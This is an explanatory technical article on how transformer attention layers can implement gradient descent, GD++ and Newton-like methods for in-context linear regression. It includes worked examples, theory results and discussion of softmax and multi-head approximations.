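# Gradient descent in the forward pass of full transformers: MLPs, normalisation, softmax and multiple heads

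## The exact match between linear attention and gradient descent, and what a full block adds

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed. Yet a trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. For example, given two French words with their English translations and then a third French word, it continues with that word's translation. Researchers call this in-context learning. Since no weight changes, the adaptation has to happen in the forward pass, the single run of computation from input to output.

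One proposal is that the forward pass carries out gradient descent, the method used to train networks. Gradient descent measures the error on the examples, finds the direction in which changing the weights reduces it fastest, and takes a step that way. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) showed that one simplified attention layer can perform exactly one such step on the examples in its input. Their layer lacks most of the components of a real transformer, so it is an open question how much of the match holds when those components are added.

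### Regression from examples in the input

The proposal is much easier to test on regression than on language, where nobody can write down the exact problem the model is supposed to solve. The usual setup comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022). For each prompt, they draw a new random weight vector $w$ and random inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, and compute the labels $y_i = w^\top x_i$. The network receives the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ as context, followed by a query, which is a new input $x_q$ without its label. Its output should be close to $w^\top x_q$. Training minimises the squared error averaged over a very large number of prompts.

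Memorising the weight vectors seen in training would not help much on this task. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters on 20-dimensional inputs, using 32 million weight vectors. Applying the best of those vectors to a new prompt would still have left an error of about 0.2, whereas the transformer reached 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. These errors are close to those of least squares, which minimises the total squared error on the examples and is the best possible method for this problem.

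### The parts of a transformer block

Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. In the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, learned matrices turn each token into a key, a value and a query vector (an unlucky clash of names with the regression query). The layer takes the dot product of one token's query vector with every key, divides by the square root of the key dimension $d_k$, and applies the softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total. The resulting weights are positive and sum to one, and the output is the values averaged with those weights:

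$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

A layer usually runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and the layer adds up their projected outputs. The original transformer had eight heads per layer.

The MLP, or feed-forward part, works on each token separately, so it cannot move information between tokens. Vaswani and colleagues' version expands a 512-number vector to 2,048 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero and projects the result back down to 512. Residual connections add each part's output to its input, so attention and the MLP edit a token's vector rather than replace it. Normalisation keeps the vectors at a standard size. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean and rescales the result, while RMSNorm only rescales. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) gives the RMSNorm formula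 for Llama-style models, with the learned scale left out, as $\sqrt{d}\,h/\lVert h\rVert$ for a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers.

The original design normalised after each residual addition. Current models mostly normalise before each part, and *OPEN-1B* (2026), the documentation of a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, writes its whole block in two lines:

$$h = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)),\qquad h_{\text{out}} = h + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)).$$

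The one-step result uses only a fragment of this. It keeps one attention head and the residual connection, drops the MLP and the normalisation, and removes the softmax. Without the softmax, attention is just a product of matrices, and the layer updates token $e_j$ by

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i (W_V e_i)(W_K e_i)^\top (W_Q e_j),$$

where $W_K$, $W_Q$ and $W_V$ produce keys, query vectors and values, and $P$ is an output projection. This is linear self-attention.

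### One layer, one gradient step

Start from the regression side. The squared loss of a linear model on the context is

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (w^\top x_i-y_i)^2 .$$

At $w=0$ its gradient is $-\frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore gives $w_1=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for the query is

$$w_1^\top x_q=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q).$$

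The right-hand side already has the form of linear attention. Each example contributes a dot product between its input and the query, multiplied by its label, and the layer only needs $x_i$ as key, $x_q$ as query vector and $y_i$ as value. To arrange this, von Oswald and colleagues put each input and its label into one token, $e_i=(x_i,y_i)$, with $(x_q,0)$ for the query. Then they choose the weights by hand. For a scalar label and a start from zero these are

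$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad P=\frac{\eta}{N}I .$$

The key and query matrices keep only the input. The value matrix discards the input and writes the label, with its sign flipped, into the label slot. The query's label slot starts at zero and ends up holding $-w_1^\top x_q$, so multiplying it by $-1$ gives exactly the prediction after the gradient step.

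The minus sign is useful because the layer applies the same update to the context tokens, turning each $y_j$ into $y_j-w_1^\top x_j$, the part of the label that the new weights fail to explain. The loss depends only on the differences between predictions and labels, so subtracting the new predictions from the labels has the same effect on it as moving the weights. The layer changes the data instead of storing $w_1$, and a second layer of the same kind can take a second step from there. Trained stacks also change the inputs, a variant called GD++.

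For two scalar examples, $x=1$ with label 2 and $x=0.5$ with label 1, the average of $y_ix_i$ is $(2+0.5)/2=1.25$, so one gradient step from zero predicts $1.25\,\eta\,x_q$. In the attention layer, the keys are 1 and 0.5 and the values are $-2$ and $-1$. The two examples contribute $-2x_q$ and $-0.5x_q$, which sum to $-2.5x_q$. Multiplying by $\eta/2$ and flipping the sign gives $1.25\,\eta\,x_q$, the same prediction as the gradient step.

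Both labels are twice their inputs, so the right answer is $2x_q$, and a learning rate of 1.6 would reach it in one step. But $\eta$ is fixed in the layer's weights, so it has to be a compromise across all the prompts the layer handles. If both examples had been $x=1$ with label 2, a learning rate of 1.6 would have given $3.2x_q$ instead of $2x_q$.

### The best a single linear layer can do

Because a hand-built set of weights does not show that training would produce anything similar, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear self-attention layer on random regression prompts, mostly with ten examples in ten dimensions. They compared it with one gradient step at the best learning rate they could find. The losses were the same, and over 10,000 new tasks the predictions and their sensitivity to the query were nearly identical. Two further checks provide stronger evidence, since different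 algorithms can agree on typical inputs. Averaging the trained weights with the hand-built ones, after a single scale correction, left the loss unchanged. When they extended the inputs beyond the training range, the trained layer and the gradient step got worse together.

*Understanding in-context learning in transformers* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024) reproduced the match and replaced the search for the learning rate with a formula. Let $s$ be the prediction after one gradient step with a learning rate of one, and let $y_q$ be the query's true label. The best learning rate is $\sum y_q s / \sum s^2$, with both sums taken over many tasks, which is the ordinary least-squares coefficient for predicting $y_q$ from $s$. Training the layer finds the same value without an explicit learning rate to tune.

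Theory then explained why. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, took Gaussian inputs with covariance $\Lambda$ and task weights drawn from a standard Gaussian. They proved that a global minimum of the training loss for one linear layer gives the prediction

$$\hat y_q = x_q^\top A\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i\right),\qquad A=\left(\frac{N+1}{N}\Lambda+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}I\right)^{-1}.$$

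This is one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which the matrix $A$ rescales the directions of the gradient before the step. Rescaling helps whenever inputs vary more in some directions than in others. With a long context, a plain gradient step predicts roughly $\eta\,x_q^\top\Lambda w$. If the first coordinate has variance 4 and the second variance 1, the first gets four times too much weight relative to the second, and no choice of $\eta$ corrects both. For large $N$, the matrix $A$ approaches $\Lambda^{-1}$, which cancels the unequal weighting.

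For small $N$ the extra terms shorten the step. In one dimension with unit variance and two examples, $A$ is one half. A layer trained to the optimum on such prompts would predict $0.625x_q$ in the worked example, although the two points determine the correct answer, $2x_q$. The step is this short because a longer one would overshoot on other pairs of points.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, independently reached nearly the same result, with noise in the labels. When inputs vary equally in all directions, the optimum is a plain gradient step. When the inputs are skewed and the task weights are skewed the opposite way, the optimum is a step preconditioned with $\Lambda^{-1}$. These steps are optimal only among the predictors this architecture allows. The best predictor overall is ridge regression (least squares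 with a penalty on large weights), which one linear layer cannot implement because it requires inverting a matrix built from the context.

Garg and colleagues' experiments on linear regression show how much accuracy this loses. One of their baselines averages the products $y_ix_i$ and uses the result as the weight vector. This is exactly one gradient step from zero with a learning rate of one, and it did far worse than their 12-layer transformer.

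The two optimality proofs identify the minimum of the loss but do not show that training reaches it. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that, for one layer, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) converges to this minimum from a suitable random starting point. However, the trained layer's weights encode the covariance of the training inputs, so if every input in a test prompt is twice as large as usual and the context is long, the layer's answer is about four times too large.

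### What the proof leaves out

Much of the theory still starts from a single linear layer. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), for instance, begins by replacing softmax with linear attention and merging the key and query matrices. The exact match with gradient descent depends on several such simplifications: no softmax, each input joined with its label in one token, no MLP, no normalisation, and a linear target. The query token is also excluded from the keys and values, but this makes no difference in a single layer that starts from zero weights, because the query's label slot is empty.

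Softmax breaks the match most obviously. Its weights are positive and sum to one, so a head that reads out labels can only return a value between the smallest and largest labels in the context. For the two points from before and a query of 2, the scores are 2 and 1, the softmax weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 1.73, whereas the right answer is 4. For a query of $-2$, the output is 1.27 and the right answer is $-4$. The problem is less severe with long prompts. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions on the data, the output of one softmax head approaches the direction of a gradient step as the context grows. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) extends training results for linear attention to softmax attention with long but finite prompts. Neither result helps with only two examples. Extra heads don't break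 the match by themselves, since their outputs simply add up, but they allow training to find something other than a gradient step.

Normalisation can destroy information that the regression needs. RMSNorm maps the tokens $(1,2)$ and $(0.5,1)$ to the same vector, about $(0.63,1.26)$, because they differ only in length. It also maps the query tokens $(3,0)$ and $(300,0)$ to the same vector, so attention contributes the same amount to both predictions when one should be a hundred times the other. Real models have much wider vectors, which could store an input's size in another form, but the hand-built weights don't do this.

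The construction assumes a format in which each token contains both an example's input and its label, because the product $y_i(x_i^\top x_q)$ uses both. In ordinary text they are separate tokens, so an earlier layer has to combine them first.

An MLP between two attention layers transforms each token nonlinearly, including the slot that holds the label. Unless it preserves the inputs and the leftover labels, the next layer works on a different regression problem from the one in the prompt. The MLP is also the part of the block that can add the most, because a linear attention layer cannot fit a nonlinear target. Suppose the labels are $y=x^2$ and the inputs are spread evenly around zero. The products $y_ix_i=x_i^3$ cancel on average, so with a long context the prediction is close to zero for every query. Training on nonlinear tasks does not fix this. Mahankali and colleagues proved that even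 when random neural networks generate the labels, the best single linear layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression loss.

### Three different claims

"Transformers do gradient descent" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one often gets quoted in support of another.

The weakest claim is that an architecture can express the algorithm. A construction, meaning a hand-written set of weights, is enough to prove this, and the matrices above are one. The claim that training finds such weights is much stronger. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that a construction does not guarantee that any training procedure will reach it. A proof about the best weights does not guarantee that training will find them either, which is why Zhang and colleagues' convergence result matters. Both claims hold for one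 linear layer on linear tasks. With more layers or more parts, researchers often have a construction and some experiments but no proof about training.

The strongest claim is that a deployed model, trained on ordinary text, uses gradient descent when it learns from examples in its prompt. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) insisted on separating this claim from the weaker one that a transformer can express the algorithm. They also raised several objections to treating the hand-built weights as a description of real models. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model, the construction would need key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, and the real ones are far denser. The projection $P=\frac{\eta}{N}I$ also depends on the number of examples, $N$, but a trained model's weights stay fixed when that number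 changes.

The first objection is weaker than it looks. Rotating the token space makes the same matrices dense without changing what the layer computes, so the number of zeros in them matters little. The second objection does apply to the linear construction, but softmax attention more or less includes the division by $N$, because its weights sum to one for any number of examples.

Shen and colleagues' objection about training is harder to answer. The networks in the regression experiments trained only on sequences of input-label pairs from the same family of tasks they were later tested on. A language model trains to predict the next word of ordinary text, most of which contains no such sequences, yet it still learns from examples in its prompt. Showing that the two kinds of training lead to the same algorithm requires measurements on the language models themselves, because no construction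 can show it.

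## GD++: stacked attention layers that also change the inputs

Stacking the hand-built layer $K$ times gives $K$ steps of gradient descent. But the stacks of linear attention layers that von Oswald and colleagues trained generally had a lower error than the same number of gradient steps at a tuned learning rate. The hand-built layer changes only the label slot of each token, while the trained stacks also change the input slot, which makes the regression problem easier for later layers.

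### Why plain gradient steps are slow

Let $X$ be the matrix whose columns are the context inputs, and let $H=XX^\top$. Up to scale, $H$ is the Hessian of the squared loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the learning rate $\eta$ absorbs the factor $1/N$, one gradient step multiplies the remaining error along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. A learning rate above $2/\lambda_{\max}$ makes the error grow in the steepest direction, and any rate below that makes slow progress in the flattest one.

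The condition number $\kappa=\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ measures the conflict. At the best single learning rate, each step multiplies the worst remaining error by $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$. For $\kappa=80$ this factor is 0.975, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 92 steps, compared with about 18 for $\kappa=16$.

The matrix $A$ in the one-layer optimum doesn't solve this, because it is fixed in the weights and reflects the average covariance over all training prompts. Even if inputs vary equally in all directions on average, 25 random points in ten dimensions won't, so the correction has to be computed from each prompt.

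### Two updates from one head

GD++ changes both slots of every token in the same layer:

$$x_j\leftarrow (I-\gamma XX^\top)\,x_j,\qquad y_j\leftarrow y_j-\eta\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i^\top x_j).$$

The second update is the gradient step from before. One head can produce both with the weights

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad P=\begin{pmatrix}-\gamma I&0\\0&\eta\end{pmatrix}.$$

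The key and query vectors are the same as in the one-step construction. The value vector now contains both the input and the sign-flipped label, and $P$ scales the two separately. The layer therefore adds $-\gamma\sum_i x_i(x_i^\top x_j) = -\gamma XX^\top x_j$ to the input slot.

The layer multiplies the query by the same matrix as the context inputs. As long as that matrix is invertible, labels that were a linear function of the old inputs are still a linear function of the new ones, and the right answer for the query stays the same. But the Hessian becomes $(I-\gamma H)H(I-\gamma H)$. Its eigenvectors are those of $H$, and each eigenvalue changes according to

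$$\lambda\;\mapsto\;\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2 .$$

With a suitable $\gamma$, large eigenvalues shrink by a bigger fraction than small ones. For example, if the two context inputs are $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, $H$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1. With $\gamma=1/7$, the first input shrinks from length 2 to $6/7$ and the second from length 1 to $6/7$. Both eigenvalues are now $36/49$, so the next layer finds the exact answer in one step if its learning rate is $49/36$. Two plain gradient steps with the same learning rate leave at least 36% of the initial error along one of the two directions.

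GD++ improves on plain gradient descent only from the second layer onward, because the first layer's gradient step uses the original inputs and so gives the same prediction. The last layer's change to the inputs has no effect on the output.

### A worked case with 25 examples

Across 10,000 tasks with 25 examples per prompt, von Oswald and colleagues found eigenvalues of $XX^\top$ between 0.097 and 7.712, a ratio of about 80. In a trained two-layer model with $\gamma=0.099$, the first layer changes each eigenvalue $\lambda$ to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. This function equals 0.095 and 0.43 at the two ends of the range and peaks at about 1.50, where $\lambda=1/(3\gamma)\approx3.37$. After one layer, every eigenvalue therefore lies between 0.095 and 1.50, and the condition number is at most about 16. The ratios of 80 and 16 are both worst cases, since the extreme eigenvalues come from different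 prompts.

A larger $\gamma$ flattens the top of the range more, but it soon does harm, because an eigenvalue equal to $1/\gamma$ maps to zero and the layer removes that direction from every input. At $\gamma=0.125$, the eigenvalue 7.712 falls to 0.01 and the bound on the condition number rises to nearly 120, worse than at the start. Minimising the worst case over this range gives $\gamma\approx0.115$, slightly above the trained value. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute the gap to the calculation, which uses only the extreme eigenvalues and ignores how often each value occurs. The trained $\gamma$ also fell as prompts got longer, from 0.179 with 10 examples to 0.029 with 100, as expected, because the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$ grow with the number of examples.

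They also noted that the input change resembles a heavily truncated Neumann series, which writes the inverse of a matrix as an infinite sum of powers. For example,

$$(I+\gamma H)^{-1}=I-\gamma H+\gamma^2H^2-\cdots$$

when $\gamma H$ is small enough, and GD++ keeps the first two terms. Plain gradient descent is a truncated series too. Starting from zero, $K$ steps give exactly the first $K$ terms of $H^{-1}=\eta\sum_k(I-\eta H)^k$, applied to $\sum_i y_ix_i$.

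Depth helps GD++ more than plain gradient descent because each GD++ layer also changes the inputs to the next. After $K$ plain steps, the remaining error is a polynomial of degree $K$ in the original eigenvalue. In GD++, each layer's eigenvalue is a cubic function of the previous layer's, so the error polynomial has degree $1+3+9+\dots+3^{K-1}=(3^K-1)/2$. With five layers, the degree is 121, compared with 5 for plain gradient descent. A higher-degree polynomial can stay close to zero over a much wider range of eigenvalues.

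### What trained stacks do

The simplest stack that von Oswald and colleagues trained applies one layer twice with the same weights. Early in training its predictions resembled those of two gradient steps. Later the model outperformed gradient descent, and its predictions became less like those of two gradient steps and almost perfectly matched those of two GD++ steps. This match required fitting only two numbers, $\eta$ and $\gamma$, and it held for inputs and task weights outside the training range. Averaging the trained weights with hand-built GD++ weights also worked, as it had for a single layer.

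For five layers with separate weights, they had to fit a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer. With those ten numbers, GD++ again matched the trained model's predictions closely, and the loss was near zero. But averaging its weights with the trained model's, after the simple scale correction used for one layer, raised the loss for most random seeds. They suspect that the scales of different layers influence one another. For instance, a stronger input change in one layer shortens the vectors that the next layer receives, and that layer can compensate with larger weights. The five-layer evidence is therefore mainly about the model's behaviour, while the evidence for the two-layer recurrent model also covers its weights.

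The match was also looser for five layers on inputs far from the training range. There, von Oswald and colleagues clipped all token values to between $-10$ and $10$ after every layer to keep training stable. Clipping makes large errors level off in both the model and GD++, so the two can look more alike than they would without it. A model with twelve full blocks, including MLPs and four heads, also came close to GD++.

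Ten applications of a single shared layer did worse than five separate layers. The eigenvalue formula suggests that this is because the inputs keep shrinking when $\gamma$ never changes. After $k$ repetitions, a typical eigenvalue is roughly $1/(2\gamma k)$, so each gradient step with a fixed learning rate makes less progress than the one before. Separate layers can take larger steps as the inputs shrink.

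Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, found the same update on a wider task. They trained linear attention to fill in a missing block of a low-rank matrix, which includes regression as the case where the block is a single number. The matrices had condition numbers around 1,000. One head per layer was enough, and the trained weight products were nearly diagonal, with only three numbers that varied from layer to layer. The resulting update was GD++ applied to blocks. In every layer $\gamma$ was about $1/\lambda_{\max}$ and the learning rate about $1.9/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue typical of a training batch at that layer. This learning rate is just under the limit at which gradient descent becomes unstable. The extracted algorithm reproduced the activations of every layer with a mean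 squared difference below 0.0006.

They then restricted the model in two ways, by giving it low-dimensional attention and by splitting the data across heads that could exchange only limited information. The model learned the same rule each time.

### Theory for several layers

Proofs are much harder for many layers than for one because the output is a high-degree polynomial in the weights. Ahn and colleagues first restricted each layer to changing only the label slot. An $L$-layer stack then performs $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent, with a matrix $A_\ell$ for each layer. For two layers with symmetric matrices and inputs that vary equally in all directions, they proved that some global minimum has diagonal matrices, which give each coordinate its own step size.

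Ahn and colleagues have a weaker result for any number of layers. When the inputs have covariance $\Sigma$ and the task weights have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, the weights with $A_\ell=a_\ell\Sigma^{-1}$ include points where the gradient of the training loss is arbitrarily close to zero. If the layers may also change the inputs, the same holds for weights that combine this preconditioner with a GD++-style change to the inputs. When $\Sigma=I$, these weights implement exactly GD++. Such critical points need not be minima, and they proved that the loss can have several of them.

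Their experiments make it more likely that these are the ones that matter. They trained three-layer stacks on five-dimensional inputs whose variances differed by a factor of up to 16. The loss approached zero, and the learned matrices approached the predicted form. The steps also grew from the first layer to the third, as GD++ requires when the inputs shrink.

In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) proved stronger results under stronger assumptions. A looped transformer applies the same layer repeatedly. Their layer writes only to the label slot, which rules out GD++, so the algorithm depends on a single preconditioner $A$. They showed that $A$ is close to $\Sigma^{-1}$ at every global minimum, and that for $\Sigma=I$ gradient flow reaches the neighbourhood of this solution. The loss is not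 convex, but its gradient stays large until the loss is small, so training cannot get stuck at a high loss.

The theorem about the minimum requires extremely long prompts, with about 41 million examples for two loops and five-dimensional inputs. In the experiments, training converged even with fewer examples than dimensions, so this requirement seems to come from the method of proof.

Shared weights also help when the data change. If the covariance of a new prompt is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the training covariance in every direction, the squared error of an optimal model trained with five loops on long prompts is at most about $0.5^{10}$, or a thousandth, of a scale set by the query and the task weights. Gatmiry and colleagues found that models trained with two or five loops kept improving when run for more loops than in training, on both familiar and shifted data. But when von Oswald and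 colleagues repeated a layer trained for a single step, the predictions diverged until they scaled each update down, for example by 0.75, because the best learning rate for a single step is too large to repeat.

*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) describes a related effect in a linear transformer that runs several iterations before it outputs the regression weights. Training with more iterations moves the model closer to a general gradient descent solver and improves its accuracy on unfamiliar data, even when the error on the training distribution is already zero.

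### Is GD++ a second-order method?

First-order methods such as gradient descent use only the slope of the loss, while second-order methods such as Newton's method also use its curvature. Plain gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to $\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$ to reach an error $\epsilon$. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) proved that GD++ with well-chosen constants needs only on the order of $\log\kappa+\log\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps, a rate typical of second-order methods.

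Their proof uses all layers but the last to even out the eigenvalues, and then takes one gradient step. If $\gamma$ is one third of $1/\lambda_{\max}$ in each layer, the order of the eigenvalues never changes and the new condition number is

$$\kappa'=\kappa\cdot\frac{4/9}{\bigl(1-\tfrac{1}{3\kappa}\bigr)^2}.$$

It falls from 80 to about 36, 16, 7.5, 3.7, 2.0, 1.27, 1.04 and 1.001. At first each layer roughly halves it. Near the end, each layer roughly squares the distance from 1, which produces the $\log\log(1/\epsilon)$ term.

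Newton's method for linear regression has to invert $H$. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, built linear transformers that do so with Newton's iteration,

$$Z_{t+1}=Z_t(2I-HZ_t),$$

where $Z_t$ approaches $H^{-1}$. To invert the number 4 from a first guess of 0.1, the iteration gives 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. Each step squares the relative error. If the iteration starts from $Z_0=\eta I$, then $T$ steps give exactly the same result as $2^T$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$.

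Gradient descent needs no extra memory because it can overwrite the labels, but Newton's iteration must store its current estimate of the inverse along with the data. The Newton construction uses $3+T$ layers for $T$ steps, two heads per layer, and tokens with $4d+3$ numbers for $d$-dimensional inputs. For ten-dimensional inputs, that is 43 numbers per token, compared with 11 for GD++. The regression stacks of von Oswald and colleagues and of Vladymyrov and colleagues had only $d+1$ numbers per token, too few for this construction.

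Giannou and colleagues also trained linear attention stacks with 64 numbers per token, enough space for either method. On ten-dimensional inputs with 50 examples, the outputs fell between those of Newton's iteration and a third-order version that cubes the error at each step. They explain this by the highest matrix power each method can produce. Two linear attention layers can reach the ninth power, two Newton steps the seventh, and two third-order steps the seventeenth. Since GD++ also triples its powers with each layer, the result fits GD++ as well as it fits a variant of Newton's method.

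Neither Newton's iteration nor GD++ describes these models outside their training range. Giannou and colleagues varied one coordinate of the query and kept the context fixed. Both methods give predictions that are linear in that coordinate, but the models' predictions stopped being linear once it went beyond the values seen in training. One possible cause is that the models' attention had no mask to keep the query out of the keys and values, so the query could affect the computation that should depend only on the context.

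### Prompts with unequal noise

Vladymyrov and colleagues looked for a task on which GD++ would fail. They gave each prompt its own noise level $\sigma$, drawn at random and hidden from the model. The best predictor is then ridge regression with a penalty of $\sigma^2$, so a good algorithm has to estimate the noise from the prompt. They trained single-head stacks on prompts of 20 examples in ten dimensions, and compared layers limited to the GD++ update with unrestricted linear attention. The errors below are the excess over the error of ridge regression with the true noise level.

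| Layers | GD++, no noise | GD++, $\sigma$ up to 5 | Unrestricted, $\sigma$ up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.768 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| 2 | 0.341 | 0.366 | 0.245 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.344 | 0.117 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.344 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 0.0000001 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| 7 | below $10^{-11}$ | 0.344 | 0.047 |

Without noise, the errors of both GD++ and unrestricted layers are close to zero from four layers on, though unrestricted layers do somewhat better with two layers (0.264) and three (0.012). With mixed noise, GD++ stops improving after three layers, at roughly the error of ridge regression with one constant penalty for every prompt (0.365). Unrestricted layers keep improving and reach a slightly lower error than ridge regression with a tuned estimate of each prompt's noise (0.049).

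Most of this gain remains when every weight matrix is diagonal, which leaves each layer with four coefficients. Two of them control the input change and the gradient step of GD++. A third shrinks the labels by an amount that depends on the sum of their squares, which can imitate the shrinkage in ridge regression. With 20 examples whose inputs have unit variance, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weights by roughly $20/(20+\sigma^2)$, which is 0.95 for $\sigma=1$ but 0.44 for $\sigma=5$. The fourth mixes labels into the inputs, which makes later gradient steps smaller when the noise is high. GD++ is therefore a good approximation to stacks trained on clean data or a single noise level, but linear attention can learn more than GD++.

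### Telling GD++ from Newton's method

GD++ and Newton's iteration both need a number of layers that grows with $\log\kappa$, so convergence speed cannot distinguish them. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) finds that trained transformers match the rate of Newton's iteration, which is evidence against plain gradient descent but does not rule out GD++.

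GD++ and the construction by Giannou and colleagues should produce different hidden states. In GD++, the vectors in the input slots change from layer to layer until they vary almost equally in all directions, and the query's label slot holds a usable prediction after every layer. The Giannou construction leaves the inputs unchanged, builds the inverse in other slots, and writes a prediction only at the end. These differences apply to the hand-built versions, and a trained network could store the same quantities in another form.

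The predictions also differ when an eigenvalue of $H$ equals $1/\gamma$. The first GD++ layer then deletes that direction, so no later layer can correct any error the first gradient step left there. Newton's iteration started from $\gamma I$ has the exact inverse in that direction from the beginning. Von Oswald and colleagues' tests with larger inputs should reach this eigenvalue. With 10 examples, their largest eigenvalue was 4.6 and $1/\gamma$ was about 5.6, so inputs only 10% longer would be enough. The two-layer recurrent model still matched GD++ on these tests, which favours GD++ for that model, although the researchers did not run Newton's iteration on the same prompts.

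### How much depth is needed

*On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, 2024) considers prompts with condition numbers from 1 to $\kappa$. Any stack of linear attention layers that handles all of them needs at least on the order of $\log\kappa$ layers, or $\sqrt\kappa$ if the attention takes a restricted form, and some stacks achieve these bounds. GD++ therefore has the best possible dependence on $\kappa$.

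Fast convergence can also reduce robustness. Gatmiry showed that stacks with separate weights for each layer can fail after a data shift on the order of $e^{-L}$ for $L$ layers, or about 0.00005 for ten layers. The degree count for GD++ suggests how this could happen, since a very high-degree polynomial that is tiny on one range of eigenvalues can be enormous just outside it. Only looped models had a loss that changed monotonically with depth.

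*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) studies how the error of deep linear attention changes with depth, width, context length and training time when the eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude, as they often do in real data. According to *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026), earlier theory for linear attention links a power law in depth to a power law in the eigenvalues of the data. Measurements on large language models suggest that their loss falls roughly as one over the number of layers, possibly because many layers do similar work and their contributions average out. That is far slower than GD++ on a clean regression problem, but the comparison is indirect, because language modelling involves much more than regression and these models use softmax attention, which the linear theory doesn't cover.

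## Softmax attention and multiple heads

A single softmax head cannot carry out the gradient step that a linear head performs exactly. Two softmax heads can approximate it very closely, and trained two-head layers do so. Softmax also lets attention fit some nonlinear functions that linear attention can't, and it helps earlier layers put each label in the same token as its input.

### One head predicts the mean label plus a correction

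Take a head that uses the inputs as keys and query vectors and the labels as values. Let $\omega$ set the size of its scores, so that example $i$ scores $s_i=\omega\,x_i^\top x_q$. When the scores are small, $e^{s_i}\approx 1+s_i$, and the softmax weight of example $i$ is about $\frac1N(1+s_i-\bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the average score. The output is then

$$\hat y\approx \bar y+\omega\,c^\top x_q,\qquad c=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i-\bar x),$$

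where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the inputs and labels in the context. The vector $c$ is the covariance of inputs and labels. It resembles the average of $y_ix_i$ in the gradient step, except that the denominator of the softmax subtracts the mean input. The other difference is the mean label $\bar y$, which has no place in a gradient step from zero.

For the two earlier examples, $x=1$ with label 2 and $x=0.5$ with label 1, the mean label is 1.5 and the covariance is $1.25-0.75\times1.5=0.125$. With $\omega=1$, the formula gives 1.75 for a query of 2 and 1.25 for a query of $-2$. These are close to the exact softmax outputs of 1.73 and 1.27, but far from the right answers, 4 and $-4$. Scaling up the output doesn't help, because it scales up the mean label too.

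A second head can remove the mean label. Give it the opposite scores, by changing $\omega$ to $-\omega$, and subtract its output from that of the first head. The mean labels cancel and the covariance terms add up. If $\mu$ is the output scale of both heads, the result is

$$\hat y\approx 2\mu\omega\,c^\top x_q .$$

This is one gradient step from zero with learning rate $\eta=2\mu\omega$, on inputs centred around their mean. For the two points, the exact output of the pair is $\mu\tanh(\omega x_q/4)$. With $\omega=1$ and $\mu=8$, a query of 2 gives 3.70. With $\omega=0.1$ and $\mu=80$, queries of 2 and $-2$ give 3.997 and $-3.997$. The match with a gradient step improves as the scores shrink and the output scale grows.

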